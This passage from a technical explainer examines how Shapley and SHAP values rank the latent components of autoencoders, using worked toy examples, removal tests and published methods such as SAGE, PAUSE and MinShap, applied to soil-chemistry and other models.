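They found these values with a linear program, a method for optimizing a quantity under linear constraints. They divided the plane into cells and treated the function's value in each cell as an unknown. The constraints set feature 1's SHAP value to zero in every cell on the ring. The program maximized the difference between two cells with the same value of feature 2 but different values of feature 1.

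For an example small enough to work out by hand, suppose two latent components have only four combinations of values in the data, all equally common: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). One decoder output is f = z₁(1 − 4z₂²). The table gives f for every pair of these values, with the observed pairs in bold.

| | z₂ = −1 | z₂ = 0 | z₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1 | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| z₁ = 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
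| z₁ = −1 | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

The output equals z₁ in all four observed pairs. For the observation (1, 0), the output with both components known is therefore 1. With only z₁ known, the average output is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, because z₂ is 0 in half of the background data and 1 or −1 in the other half. The average is 0 with only z₂ known and 0 with neither known.

Adding z₁ therefore changes the value by −1 if it comes first and by +1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. For z₂ the changes are 0 and 2, so its SHAP value is 1. The other observations work the same way, so over the whole dataset z₁ has a scaled value of 0 and z₂ has one of 1, even though the output equals z₁.

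### SHAP values on the extended support

Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this by also calculating SHAP values for combinations outside the data. They define an extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but all features are independent. The extended support is the set of all combinations that can occur under this distribution. In the example, it contains all nine cells of the table, while the data cover only four.

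By their Theorem 6, a function does not depend on a feature anywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on that support. In the example, z₁ has a SHAP value of −2 at the unobserved pair (1, 1), so the function depends on z₁. If every combination of values can occur in the data, zero SHAP values over the data's own support are enough to rule out dependence.

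The proof writes a SHAP value as A minus B, where A is a weighted average of the values of coalitions that include the feature, and B is a weighted average of the values of those that don't. B cannot depend on the feature's value. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A cannot depend on the feature's value either. A includes the full coalition, whose value is the function itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the averaging in A is reversible, so the function cannot depend on the feature.

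Fitted decoders rarely produce exact zeros, so analysts need the approximate version, Theorem 11. It covers functions with outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, with both the background and the explained points drawn from the extended distribution. Then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies

average of (f − g)² < P²ε

where P is the number of features and the average is also over the extended distribution.

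The factor P² comes from the functional ANOVA decomposition. With independent inputs, a component's SHAP value includes at least 1/P of every effect that involves the component. These effects are uncorrelated, so the mean squared SHAP value is at least 1/P² of their combined variance. That variance equals the mean squared error from averaging the component out. The error is therefore at most P² times the mean squared SHAP value, a bound that also appears in the proof of Theorem 11. If the decoder has no interactions beyond pairs, the smallest share is one half, and P² can be replaced by 4.

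The published form of the bound is very loose for 17 components, because P² is 289. A constant guess has a mean squared error of at most 0.25 for an output between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0009. With five components, ε must be below 0.01.

Suppose the mean absolute SHAP values of one soil output add up to 0.2 after rescaling the output to this range. A component with a scaled value of 0.004 then has an ε of 0.0008, and the bound is 0.23, hardly better than the constant guess. The squared version gives a much tighter bound. If the SHAP values are roughly Gaussian, their mean square is about 0.000001 and the bound is 0.0003, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 2% of the output's range. Anyone who wants to justify dropping a component should therefore calculate the mean squared SHAP value too.

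### Shuffling the columns

Real datasets contain samples from the original distribution rather than the extended one, but converting them is easy. For latent components, the procedure is:

1. Put the estimated components in a table with one row per observation and one column per component.
2. Shuffle each column separately. This keeps each component's distribution but breaks the links between components.
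3. Run Kernel SHAP on the decoder, using the shuffled table both as background data and as the observations to explain.
4. Average the absolute SHAP values for each component.

Theorem 12 gives a guarantee for this procedure. If the resulting average is at most ε, the bound becomes P²(ε + η), where η measures how far this sample's averages are from those Kernel SHAP would approach with unlimited data. The guarantee holds even if Kernel SHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly, but it requires a large sample when there are many components. With 17 components, for example, an η of 0.001 adds 0.29 to the bound.

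With enough data, shuffling gives both components in the four-pair example a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5. This corrects the false zero for z₁ but does not improve the ranking for the observed data, where the output equals z₁ and z₂ is irrelevant. A small score after shuffling supports dropping a component, but a large one may reflect only how the decoder behaves on combinations that never occur.

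### Latent components and missing combinations

If the latent components are independent, the original and extended distributions are the same. Shuffling then changes the scores only by chance, and it is safer to infer from a low score that a component can be dropped. But iVAE assumes independence only given the auxiliary variable, so two components can still be correlated, for instance if both are high in the north and low in the south.

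Suppose two such components average 5 in the north and −5 in the south, with a variance of 1 within each region. A northern sample with the pair (5, −5) would need one component to fall ten standard deviations below its mean, so no dataset will contain one, although the Gaussian model allows it. If the regions have equally many samples, shuffling creates such mixed pairs in about half the rows. Ordinary interventional SHAP values also use them.

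A decoder's output for these pairs is hard to predict. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) tests decoders on combinations of latent values that were absent from training. An additive decoder, which sums separate functions of separate groups of components, produced good images of the new combinations in its best and median runs, while a decoder without this structure produced poor images even in its best run. The soil and weather decoders are ordinary neural networks, which also lack an additive structure.

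If a decoder is additive in the individual components, the ring problem cannot arise. A component's SHAP value is then its own function at that observation minus the function's average, so it can be zero throughout the data only if the function is constant there. For other decoders, the cancellation requires particular outputs for the missing combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to search for such outputs, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation, especially for all 18 soil elements and several components at once. The conclusion about the soil decoder therefore remains plausible, but the ring example shows that it needs a direct check.

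Some premises of the theorems hold automatically for a fitted model. The analyst can run the decoder on any combination of components without knowing the true mixing function, but the guarantee then applies only to the decoder. Log-ratios have no fixed limits, so they need rescaling before the published bound applies, although the squared version needs only a finite variance.

The independence of the components needs checking, for example by training a flexible classifier to distinguish the original rows of the component table from shuffled ones. If the classifier does no better than chance on new rows, the components are probably close to independent.

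If the components are dependent, the average error can be small over the extended distribution but larger over the data. In the four-pair example, each observed pair is twice as common in the data as in the extended distribution, so the mean squared error over the data can be up to twice the bound. With strong dependence, this factor can be much larger.

### Collapsed components that still contain information

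A component that the decoder ignores may still contain information about the observations. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) studies this in collapsed components, for which the encoder's mean barely changes from one observation to the next.

In a VAE, collapse and a low SHAP score usually occur together, although they are different properties. A collapsed component varies little, while a SHAP score measures the decoder's response and does not depend on the component's scale. During training, the decoder receives each component with added noise, and in a collapsed component the noise is far larger than the variation in the mean. Training therefore tends to produce a decoder that does not use that component.

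Clapham and colleagues trained 180 models on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of toys (smallNORB) and simple shapes (dSprites). They used four kinds of model, with five settings and three random seeds for each dataset:

- iVAEs, with the image's class label as the auxiliary variable.
- β-VAEs, which multiply the penalty term of a VAE by a constant β.
- Least-volume autoencoders, which Chen and Fuge (2024) introduced in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*. These have no random noise and penalize the product of the components' spreads.
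- Autoencoders with a simple penalty on large latent values, as a control in which no collapse was expected.

In 96 of the models, including 39 of the 45 iVAEs, the components split clearly into a collapsed group and an active group. None of the control models had such a split.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the class label from the components. They first standardized every component to a variance of one, so that a small scale would not put a weak signal at a disadvantage. For iVAEs on smallNORB, the active components alone gave an accuracy of 63.8%. Adding the collapsed ones raised it to 96.7%, while adding random noise instead gave 61.2%. On dSprites, the collapsed components raised accuracy from 43.1% to 80.1%. The gains for the β-VAEs were only about six points.

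Clapham and colleagues divided the credit using a Shapley game with two players, the active block and the collapsed block, and label accuracy as the payoff. For the smallNORB iVAEs, accuracy is about 21% with neither block, 64% with the active block, 88% with the collapsed block and 97% with both. The collapsed block adds 67 points if it is added first and 33 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50. The active block adds 43 or 9, for a value of 26, so the collapsed block gets about two thirds of the credit. Across all datasets, the collapsed block's share was 67% for iVAEs, 49% for least-volume autoencoders and 42% for β-VAEs.

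Large blocks tend to get large shares simply because they contain more components. To control for this, the researchers randomly reassigned the components to two blocks of the original sizes and recalculated the Shapley values, repeating this 150 times on each of 20 splits into training and test data. The collapsed iVAE block scored 0.91 accuracy points above a random block of the same size, which could be due to chance. A collapsed iVAE component therefore contributed about as much as an average component of the same model. In the β-VAEs and least-volume autoencoders, the collapsed blocks scored 3.7 and 3.6 points below random blocks, respectively.

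The iVAE average combines very different results across datasets. The collapsed block scored 6.1 points above a random block on dSprites, but 1.6 below on smallNORB and 3.6 below on MNIST. When the researchers instead compared three collapsed iVAE components with three active ones, the collapsed components scored 4.6 points higher. They explain that the collapsed components largely repeat the same label information, so a few of them do well but the full block adds little beyond its size.

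Collapsed components can contain more than a copy of the label, which an iVAE encoder receives as an input. Clapham and colleagues tested this by predicting properties that are statistically independent of the label. On dSprites, the collapsed components raised accuracy for an object's size from 41.0% to 51.2%, and for its position from 17.1% to 23.0%, which a copy of the label could not do. The collapsed components of a β-VAE, 118 out of 128, also retained such information, so having more components than the data need can be enough to produce this effect.

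The collapsed block's information is in the encoder's means and disappears once noise is added. On smallNORB, the accuracy of the collapsed iVAE block fell from 87.5% with the means to 20.1% with sampled values, which is no better than chance. This explains how a component can be useless to the decoder and still useful to someone who analyses the means, which Sipilä and colleagues use as their estimated components.

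The five low-scoring soil components could therefore contain information about location, because the encoder receives each sample's map square. This is only a possibility, since Clapham and colleagues tested image models with class labels rather than spatial data, but it is a reason not to assume that low-scoring components are noise.

### Testing a removal

The most direct test is to remove the components and measure how much the error increases. Chen and Fuge do this by fixing a latent dimension at its mean, running the decoder and comparing the reconstruction error with the original. They also prove that if the decoder's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, removing a set of dimensions increases the error by at most K√(Σσᵢ²), where the σᵢ are their standard deviations. For five dimensions with standard deviations of 0.01 and K = 1, the increase is at most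 about 0.022. Their decoders have a built-in limit on K. Without one, K can be very large, so the analyst has to measure the increase.

In the four-pair example, fixing z₁ at its mean of 0 makes every output 0. The mean squared error is then 0.5, the output's entire variance. Fixing z₂ at its mean causes no error. The test therefore reverses the SHAP ranking, in which z₁ scored 0 and z₂ scored 1.

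For a real model, the test has four steps:

1. On data not used for training, fix all the candidate components at their means together and run the decoder. Testing them one by one is not enough, because the losses in a nonlinear model generally do not add up. Chen and Fuge remove dimensions in order of increasing standard deviation until the joint loss exceeds 1% of the loss from removing every dimension.
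2. Compare the errors separately for each measured variable, and look at the observations with the largest increases. An average can hide a component that matters for one variable or a few samples.
3. If the error rises, retrain the model with fewer components before deciding that they are necessary. Fixing a component at its mean can create combinations that were absent from training, and a retrained model may not need the component. Sipilä and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they chose the number of weather components.
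4. If the components have another use, such as classifying samples, test that use as well. Standardize the components and compare the results with and without the candidates, using the same number of columns of random noise as a control.

The first step also takes far less computation than calculating SHAP values. For the soil data, it needs one additional decoder run per sample, or about 2,100 in all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise do not recommend average SHAP values as the first choice for eliminating features, since better methods exist. They aim to make a common practice sound. In the ten scientific applications they list, researchers mostly used the scores to choose features for closer study and were cautious about discarding any.

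Clapham and colleagues cite an early test from 2016, in which Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov removed the inactive dimensions of their models. The log-likelihood of test data changed by less than 0.06, so those dimensions contributed almost nothing to modelling the data. An equivalent test for the soil model would fix the five lowest-scoring components at their means and measure how the errors change for all 18 elements. A separate test could predict each sample's region from the components with and without those five, to check whether they contain information the decoder does not use.

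## Rankings by reconstruction error, prediction and other payoffs

In the four-pair example above, SHAP ranks z₂ first, but the removal test ranks z₁ first. Both calculations are correct. Mean absolute SHAP values measure how far a component moves the decoder's output, while the removal test measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes without that component. The Shapley formula divides whatever payoff the analyst chooses, so calling a component "important" means little unless the analyst names the payoff.

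### An example in which the order flips

Take the model from the rotation example, with independent Gaussian components that have mean zero and variance one:

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = 2z₁, x₃ = z₂

Suppose each observation also has a label, "positive" if z₂ is above zero and "negative" otherwise. A separate classifier always predicts the label correctly from x₃.

The first payoff is the reduction in squared reconstruction error, summed over the three outputs. When neither component is known, the best guess for every output is zero, and the average error is the total variance, 6. Knowing z₁ reduces the error by 5 and knowing z₂ reduces it by 1, regardless of which is learned first, so their Shapley values are 5 and 1.

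Now let the payoff be the classifier's accuracy. If z₂ is unknown, the classifier uses a value from the background data and is right half the time, whether or not z₁ is known. Knowing z₂ raises the accuracy from 50% to 100%, so z₂ gets all the credit.

| Payoff | Share of z₁ | Share of z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the changes in the outputs (average scaled values) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reduction in squared reconstruction error | 0.83 | 0.17 |
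| Accuracy of the classifier | 0 | 1 |

Someone who wants to store the data as a single number per observation should keep z₁, while someone who wants to predict the label should keep z₂. More data or a better Shapley algorithm would not resolve this disagreement between the rankings.

### Pruning an autoencoder with Shapley values

An autoencoder with too few latent dimensions loses detail, and one with too many stores more than it needs to. A common way to find a good number is to train a separate model for each candidate. Trunz, Weinmann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient structuring of the latent space for controllable data reconstruction and compression*, rank the dimensions of a single model instead:

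1. Train a model with more dimensions than it should need, for about half the planned training time, until the loss has almost levelled off.
2. Take a sample of latent vectors and estimate each dimension's Shapley value. Unknown dimensions are zero, and a dimension's contribution is the absolute change in the decoder's output, added up over the outputs.
3. Sort the dimensions and decide how many to keep from the cumulative contributions and the reconstruction errors.
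4. Delete the other dimensions and finish training.

The second step uses Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which estimates a dimension's average effect on random coalitions of each size without running the decoder on every coalition. Doubling the number of dimensions roughly quadruples the computing time, whereas in an exact calculation it would square the number of coalitions.

Trunz and colleagues tested the method on measurements of how leather, fabric and carpet look under different lighting and viewing directions. Of 32 dimensions, the top 8 made up 98% of the total contribution for one leather sample, but a fabric needed 12 and a carpet 17. An earlier network had used 8 for every material. The researchers then pruned the three models to 5, 7 and 9 dimensions, and the pruned models had nearly the same errors as models trained from scratch at the same sizes. The ranking took about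 8 minutes, while a full training run took about 4 hours.

The second test used an image compression network with 32 channels:

| Channels kept | Share of total contribution | Increase in test error |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 98% | 3% |
| 25 | 95% | 7% |
| 22 | 92% | 10% |
| 7 | 58% | 75% |

The contribution percentages are therefore a poor guide to the loss of quality, which has to be measured separately.

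These results show that the ranking is useful for pruning, but not that Shapley values are needed to produce it. The experiments compared it only with a random ordering. A ranking by how much the error rises when each dimension is removed would have been a harder test. The number of dimensions kept also depends on the starting size. Starting from 128 dimensions, the method kept 12, 15 and 17 for the three materials instead of 5, 7 and 9, and needed a second round of pruning.

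### What the linear proof covers

Trunz and colleagues support their method with a theorem about singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes a matrix A as a sum of simple pieces, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the singular value σᵢ is the size of the piece. Keeping the k pieces with the largest singular values gives the best rank-k approximation of A.

In the theorem, the players are the pieces, and the payoff of a coalition C is the error that remains when only its pieces are used, v(C) = ‖A − A_C‖. The theorem states that

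σᵢ ≥ σⱼ if and only if φᵢ ≤ φⱼ

The inequality changes direction because the payoff is an error, so the most useful pieces have the most negative Shapley values.

This follows from comparing two pieces i and j with σᵢ ≥ σⱼ. Adding i to a coalition that contains neither leaves j missing, while adding j leaves i missing, so the error after adding i is at most the error after adding j. The difference φᵢ − φⱼ is a positively weighted sum of the differences between these errors, so φᵢ ≤ φⱼ. If σᵢ > σⱼ, this inequality is strict, because when all the other pieces are present, the error is σⱼ after adding i and σᵢ after adding j.

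For example, take singular values of 3 and 1, with the error measured by the norm that equals the largest missing singular value. The error is 3 with neither piece, 1 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 0 with both, so the Shapley values are −2.5 for the first piece and −0.5 for the second.

The theorem assumes that the players are the pieces of a singular value decomposition. The dimensions of a linear autoencoder may not be, and ranking them does not make them the best possible set.

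The algorithm also uses a different payoff from the theorem: changes in the decoder's output instead of the reconstruction error. Trunz and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the theorem still applies if contributions are absolute values. But adding up absolute changes over several outputs can reverse the order. Consider this decoder, whose components are equally spread:

x₁ = 3z₁, x₂ = 2z₂, x₃ = 2z₂

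The singular values are 3 for z₁ and √8, or about 2.83, for z₂, so z₁ should come first. A one-unit change in z₁ moves the outputs by 3 in total, while the same change in z₂ moves them by 4, so the algorithm would rank z₂ first. The proof shows that Shapley values can recover the optimal order in the linear case, but it does not guarantee that this algorithm will.

### Attributing the reconstruction error

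Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023), in *PAUSE*, use Shapley values to divide the reconstruction error among the latent components. They work with gene expression data, which record how active each gene is in a sample. In their main models, every latent component belongs to a biological pathway, a set of genes involved in the same process, and is connected only to those genes. A biologist therefore knows which process a component is meant to represent, but not how much it matters in a particular dataset.

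The error for one sample is ℓ(z) = ‖x − g(z)‖², where g is the decoder. PAUSE divides it with the Aumann-Shapley value, a continuous relative of the Shapley value. Instead of adding components one at a time, it moves them all together along a straight line from a baseline z′ to their actual values z. The baseline can be all zeros or the components' means. The value of component i is

φᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂ℓ(z′ + α(z − z′)) / ∂zᵢ] dα

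The derivative gives the rate at which the error changes with component i, and the integral averages this rate along the line. The values add up to the error at z minus the error at the baseline. PAUSE averages them over all samples and keeps their signs, because a reduction in error is a gain whichever way the output moved. Janizek and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but it needs a differentiable decoder.

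For a linear decoder that reproduces x = 3z₁ + z₂ exactly, with a baseline of zero, the formula gives

φ₁ = −3z₁(3z₁ + z₂) and φ₂ = −z₂(3z₁ + z₂)

If the components are independent with mean zero and variance one, the averages are −9 and −1. These are the negatives of the components' contributions to the variance, which supports the researchers' comparison of their scores to the eigenvalues in principal component analysis.

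In individual samples, the Shapley values can differ in sign. At z = (1, −1), they are −6 for z₁ and +2 for z₂. The measured value there is 2, and a decoder that knows only z₂ returns −1, so the error rises from 4 to 9. This contradicts Janizek and colleagues, who write that all the values should have the same sign because more information about a pathway should never increase the error. The averages are still meaningful, but a value of the "wrong" sign in one sample is not necessarily a fault in the model.

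The researchers tested PAUSE on three single-cell datasets, splitting each into training and test data ten times. In one test, they replaced the top-ranked pathways with their means and measured how fast the error rose. In the other, they trained new models on only the top-ranked pathways and measured how fast the error fell. In both tests, PAUSE did better than random order, rankings by the latent variables' spread or distance from the prior, and a ranking that used the cells' labels. The first test strongly favours PAUSE because it measures almost the same quantity that PAUSE divides among the pathways. The retraining test is better evidence that the ranking identifies pathways a new model would need.

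The method is also fast. In a model with 203 pathways and 11,982 cells, the scores took about 23 seconds to compute, compared with 13 minutes for training.

The flip in the example also occurs in these data. In blood cells, the pathway for interferon gamma signalling was among the ten best at distinguishing cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signalling protein, from untreated cells. It was not in PAUSE's top ten because it accounted for less of the overall variation. In intestinal cells from mice infected with a roundworm, the same happened to a pathway that helps cells present fragments of pathogens to the immune system. Janizek and colleagues recommend using both kinds of ranking when labels are available.

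They also applied PAUSE to brain samples from studies of Alzheimer's disease. The highest-ranked component corresponded to oxidative phosphorylation, which supplies cells with energy, and four of its 20 most influential genes encode parts of a protein group called mitochondrial Complex I. The researchers then reduced the activity of 13 related genes in worms that produce a toxic human protein linked to the disease, and this delayed the worms' paralysis in every case.

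This is evidence that Complex I affects the protein's toxicity in worms. It is weaker evidence for the ranking, because the researchers did not test genes from low-ranked pathways to see whether a high rank makes such an effect more likely. They compared these worms only with worms given an inactive treatment and worms with reduced activity of daf-2, a gene whose suppression was already known to protect them.

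### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced Shapley additive global importance, or SAGE, which Sipilä and colleagues name as a direction for future work. It applies to any model f that predicts a target Y. The payoff of a coalition is the reduction in average loss compared with always predicting the mean output:

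v(C) = E[loss(mean output, Y)] − E[loss(f_C, Y)]

Here f_C is the model's prediction given only the inputs in C. To rank latent components, an analyst would take f to be the decoder, Y the measured variables and the loss the squared reconstruction error. The analyst would still have to decide how to weight the variables, as with average scaled values.

The algorithm picks a random observation and a random order of the inputs. It starts from the mean prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time, filling in the rest from background data. Each input gets credit for the change in loss when it is revealed. The algorithm repeats this and averages the credits until the largest standard error is small compared with the range of the scores, for instance 1%. Explaining the loss at every observation with SHAP and averaging the results gives the same scores, but in tests by Covert and colleagues this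 took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

An imperfect decoder shows how SAGE differs from mean absolute SHAP values. Suppose the measured variable is x = z₁, but the decoder returns z₁ + 0.5z₂, where the components are independent with mean zero and variance one. The mean absolute SHAP values, scaled to sum to one, are 0.67 for z₁ and 0.33 for z₂. The squared error is 1 with neither component known, 0 with only z₁, 1.25 with only z₂ and 0.25 with both, so the SAGE values are 1 for z₁ and −0.25 for z₂. The two methods differ in sign for z₂ because it changes the output in a way that makes the reconstruction worse, and mean absolute SHAP values measure only the size of the change.

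Covert and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how useful a set of inputs is. On each of five datasets, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of the inputs, then compared each model's performance with the total score of its inputs. The correlations for SAGE ranged from 0.487 for images of handwritten digits to 0.994 for bank marketing data. A much simpler method, which shuffles one input at a time and measures the drop in performance, had correlations within 0.003 of SAGE's on every dataset and slightly higher on one. The experiments did not include mean absolute SHAP values, which the researchers classify as unrelated to performance.

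*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes SAGE for giving importance to inputs that a model does not use but that are correlated with ones it does. As a result, most inputs can get non-zero scores, which makes it hard to choose a short list. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE credits unused inputs and suggest that this is sometimes desirable. As with SHAP values, the credit comes from the conditional value function. In practice, their algorithm replaces this function with background data.

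### Replacing a component with zero, its mean or background values

These methods also differ in what they put in place of an unknown component, and that choice can change a ranking even if the payoff stays the same. Suppose a component z has mean 5 and variance 1, and the decoder returns x = z. A second model learns u = z − 5, and its decoder returns x = u + 5. The two models produce identical outputs. The table gives the average squared error for each of four ways of removing the component.

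| Replacement | Error with z | Error with u |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 1 |
| The component's mean | 1 | 1 |
| One random background value | 2 | 2 |
| Average output over many background values | 1 | 1 |

Setting z to zero moves it five standard deviations from its mean, while setting u to zero leaves it at its mean. A component can therefore rank at the top just because its origin is far from the data.

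Replacing a component with zero is reasonable when zero has a meaning for that component. The prior of a plain VAE encourages components to average about zero, and in a sparse autoencoder, zero means that a feature is inactive. But the components of an iVAE have no natural zero.

Setting a component to its mean avoids the problem with using the origin, but a nonlinear decoder can still cause other problems. If x = z² and z is a standard Gaussian, setting z to its mean gives an output of 0, while the average of x is 1. The average squared error is then 3, compared with 2 when the decoder's outputs are averaged over background values. The mean can also fall in a gap between two clusters, where the decoder had no training data.

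Background values avoid both problems but, as with SHAP values, can create combinations that never occur. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional sampling in principle because its predictions are, on average, closest to the full model's, so it is the least likely to exaggerate the damage from removing an input.

### Prediction by a separate model

The label example needs a payoff that comes from a classifier, and de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, provide one. Their aim is to explain image classifiers through a few latent components, such as an object's size or position, instead of thousands of pixels. To find the payoff of a coalition for one image, they:

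1. encode the image and a second, randomly chosen image,
2. combine the known components of the first with the remaining components of the second,
3. decode the combination into a new image, and
4. record the probability that the classifier gives to the class of interest.

The payoff is the average probability over many second images, and the Shapley formula divides it among the components. For an overall ranking, the researchers use the probability of each image's correct class and average the signed Shapley values over the data. These averages add up to the model's accuracy above what it would get from the class frequencies alone, so each component's score is its share of that excess.

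The method was tested on a case with a known answer. The dSprites dataset contains simple shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position, and a fixed rule classified the images by the number of white pixels in the top half. The overall scores were high for vertical position and size and low for the other components, as they should be.

In a second test, a rule detected whether a handwritten digit contained a closed hole. The component for the digit's identity scored highest, which makes sense because a 0 or an 8 almost always has a hole and a 1 almost never does. But the model had partly mixed stroke thickness with hole size, and de Mijolla and colleagues warn that this can distort the explanation.

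The classifier receives decoded images, so if it relies on a detail that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, no component gets credit for that detail. An analyst should check that the classifier makes the same predictions for the original and decoded images before trusting the scores.

Some useful descriptions of data have no decoder. *Latent SHAP* (2022) needs only a one-way map from the raw inputs to interpretable features, and models the statistical relationship between the two. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) applies it to images, text and cybersecurity, with models that include ensembles and large language models. In principle, this approach could rank components from time-contrastive learning, which estimates an unmixing function but no mixing function. However, a statistical relationship does not show how the prediction would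 change if a component changed, so a component could get credit for being correlated with something the model uses.

*XVAE-WMT*, the method for separating heart and lung sounds, shows why researchers need to state the payoff. The researchers use SHAP to keep the top 96 (75%) of the autoencoder's 128 latent dimensions. They write that SHAP ranks the dimensions by how much they contribute to separating the clusters of heart and lung sounds. But they do not specify the function whose output SHAP divides, which could be a classifier trained on the labels, a clustering score or something else.

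The researchers also report that the 75% cutoff preserves separation quality, but they compared cutoffs by how well the latent vectors form clusters, not by how clean the separated sounds are. If each source keeps its own top 96 of the 128 dimensions, the two sets share at least 64, so the selection alone can't keep the sources far apart.

### Credit for redundant components

Suppose the model in the label example had a third component, z₃, that is an exact copy of z₂. Either z₂ or z₃ would then be enough to predict the label. Whichever of the two becomes known first raises the accuracy by 50 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 25 points.

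This divides credit fairly but is a poor way to select components, because both score well even though one of them is unnecessary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen gave counterexamples showing that the Shapley axioms alone do not make a score suitable for choosing a subset. The game has to match what the analyst wants from the selected set.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep the game but replace the average over orders with the minimum. They illustrate this with a chain of variables in which each equals the previous one plus independent noise:

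X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y

If X₁ and all the noise terms have a variance of one, the reductions in squared error when predicting Y are:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known first | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Known last | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum over all orders | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X₁ and X₂ help only when X₃ is unknown. Their Shapley values are still positive, since the average includes orders in which they come before X₃. Only X₃ adds something in every order, so only its minimum contribution is positive.

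Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum is zero exactly when a variable adds nothing to all the others together. The proof assumes that a variable that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Interactions can violate this assumption. If Y = z₁z₂, with independent, mean-zero components, neither component reduces the squared error on its own, although together they determine Y. Both minimums are zero, so MinShap would discard both. The paper's assumptions exclude this case, but a nonlinear model of real data may well contain it. Zheng and Raskutti also offer less strict versions that require a variable to matter in a chosen number of orders instead of all of them.

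In the label example, z₂ and z₃ are exact copies, so each has a minimum of zero because the other makes it redundant. Dropping both would lose the label, so an analyst should remove one component at a time and recalculate.

With unlimited data, leaving out one variable and retraining the model would identify the same variables as MinShap. The argument for MinShap is that its results are more stable when data are limited. In simulations with 20 variables and 3,000 observations, Zheng and Raskutti measured how much the selected sets overlapped between repetitions, where 1 means identical sets. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98 in the four settings, and leaving out one variable scored between 0.67 and 0.74. Repeating the leave-one-out method on many subsamples made it about as accurate as MinShap in three of the four settings, but it took longer than MinShap. MinShap also requires a lot of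 computation, since 50 orders of 20 variables require about 1,000 fitted models.

### Matching the payoff to the question

| Payoff | Question the ranking answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes in the decoder's output | Which components move the outputs most? | Gives credit for changes that make the outputs less accurate |
| Reduction in reconstruction error | Which components does the model need to reproduce the data? | Can rank a component low even if it determines a label |
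| Accuracy of a separate classifier | Which components does this classifier rely on? | Misses information that the decoder loses |
| Smallest gain in prediction over all orders | Which components add something the others lack? | Can discard both of two copies, or both parts of an interaction |

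## What a high score says about a component's meaning

Even when a ranking correctly identifies the component that affects the outputs most, an analyst may not know what that component is. The analyst needs a separate calculation on the encoder to find out which measurements determine the component, and evidence from outside the model to find out what it stands for. In the soil study, the answers to these two questions differ considerably for IC1, which narrowly ranked first.

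### Reading a component in two directions

Sipilä and colleagues scored both the decoder and the encoder of their soil model. The table gives some of the results for IC1.

| Element | IC1's share of the effects on the element (decoder) | The element's share of the effects on IC1 (encoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.404 | 0.055 |
| Vanadium | 0.381 | 0.093 |
| Silicon | 0.300 | 0.078 |
| Manganese | 0.252 | 0.042 |
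| Barium | 0.223 | 0.128 |

Iron has the largest decoder share for IC1 but ranks only tenth of 18 in the encoder, where its share is about what an even split would give (0.056). Barium ranks first in the encoder and ninth in the decoder. The second component is more consistent, because calcium ranks first in both, with a share of 0.410 in the decoder and 0.221 in the encoder.

The two columns are shares of different totals. The decoder value for iron means that IC1 accounts for 40.4% of the summed effects of all 17 components on iron. The encoder value means that iron accounts for 5.5% of the summed effects of all 18 elements on IC1.

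This limits the comparisons a reader can make. IC1 has a smaller share for barium than for iron, but it would still move barium more if the components together moved barium twice as much as iron. Encoder shares also add up to one even for a component that the decoder barely uses. Magnesium has a share of 0.171 in IC13, more than any element has in IC1, although IC13's average scaled value in the ranking is 0.007.

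Even without this difference in totals, the two directions can disagree. Take three measurements and three independent, equally spread components:

x₁ = 3z₁ + z₃, x₂ = z₁ + z₂, x₃ = z₁ − z₂

The scaled value of z₁ is 0.75 for x₁ and 0.5 for each of the others. But solving for z₁ gives

z₁ = (x₂ + x₃)/2

x₁ is the measurement that z₁ influences most, but it does not appear in the formula, so its encoder share is zero. It also contains z₃, which no other measurement contains, so an encoder that used x₁ could not remove the error that z₃ adds. Iron may be similar. Components other than IC1 account for about 60% of the effects on it, and the encoder may get a cleaner estimate of IC1 from other elements.

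### Log-ratios as encoder inputs

The encoder scores are harder to interpret because the 18 log-ratios in a soil sample always add to zero. Suppose a component is the log-ratio of iron. In every real sample, it also equals minus the sum of the other 17 log-ratios. The scores assign all the credit to iron if the encoder uses the first formula, and none if it uses the second.

The standard conversion to 17 coordinates gives a third formula because it in effect subtracts the mean of the 18 values first. Iron then has a coefficient of 17/18, and every other element has −1/18. If all the log-ratios have the same spread, iron's share is exactly one half.

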